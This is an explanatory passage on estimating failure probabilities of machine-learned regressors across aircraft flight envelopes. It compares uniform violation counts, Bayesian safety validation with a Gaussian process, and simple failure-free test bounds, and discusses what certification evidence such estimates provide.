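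The violation counts in the Bombardier study give rare and common flight conditions equal importance, a weakness that weighting by real conditions addresses. Suppose a regressor fails in two regions of the flight envelope. The first covers 5% of the envelope but only 0.01% of flying time, and the second covers 0.5% of the envelope and 0.2% of flying time. A uniform search would find ten times as many failures in the first region, although the second would cause 20 times as many in service.

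Moss and colleagues report more accurate estimates than other methods, with orders of magnitude fewer samples. But the estimate depends on the Gaussian process. If the search never finds a small failure region, the Gaussian process will probably predict success there, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also depends on how often each condition occurs, which a manufacturer may not know for a new aircraft.

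The 2023 announcement shows that the company was using the method during a certification process, but not that the FAA accepted the estimated failure probability as evidence, then or later. The FAA could also have given it little weight, since the researchers described it as a supplement.

Engineers could apply the same method to a performance regressor by counting any error above a set tolerance as a failure. It would be most useful when the reference is a slow simulation. If one reference run takes an hour, the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence would take 125 days on one computer. Bayesian safety validation might need far fewer runs, but its result depends on how accurately the Gaussian process predicts the outcome of untested conditions. The simpler bound requires only that the test cases be independent and representative.
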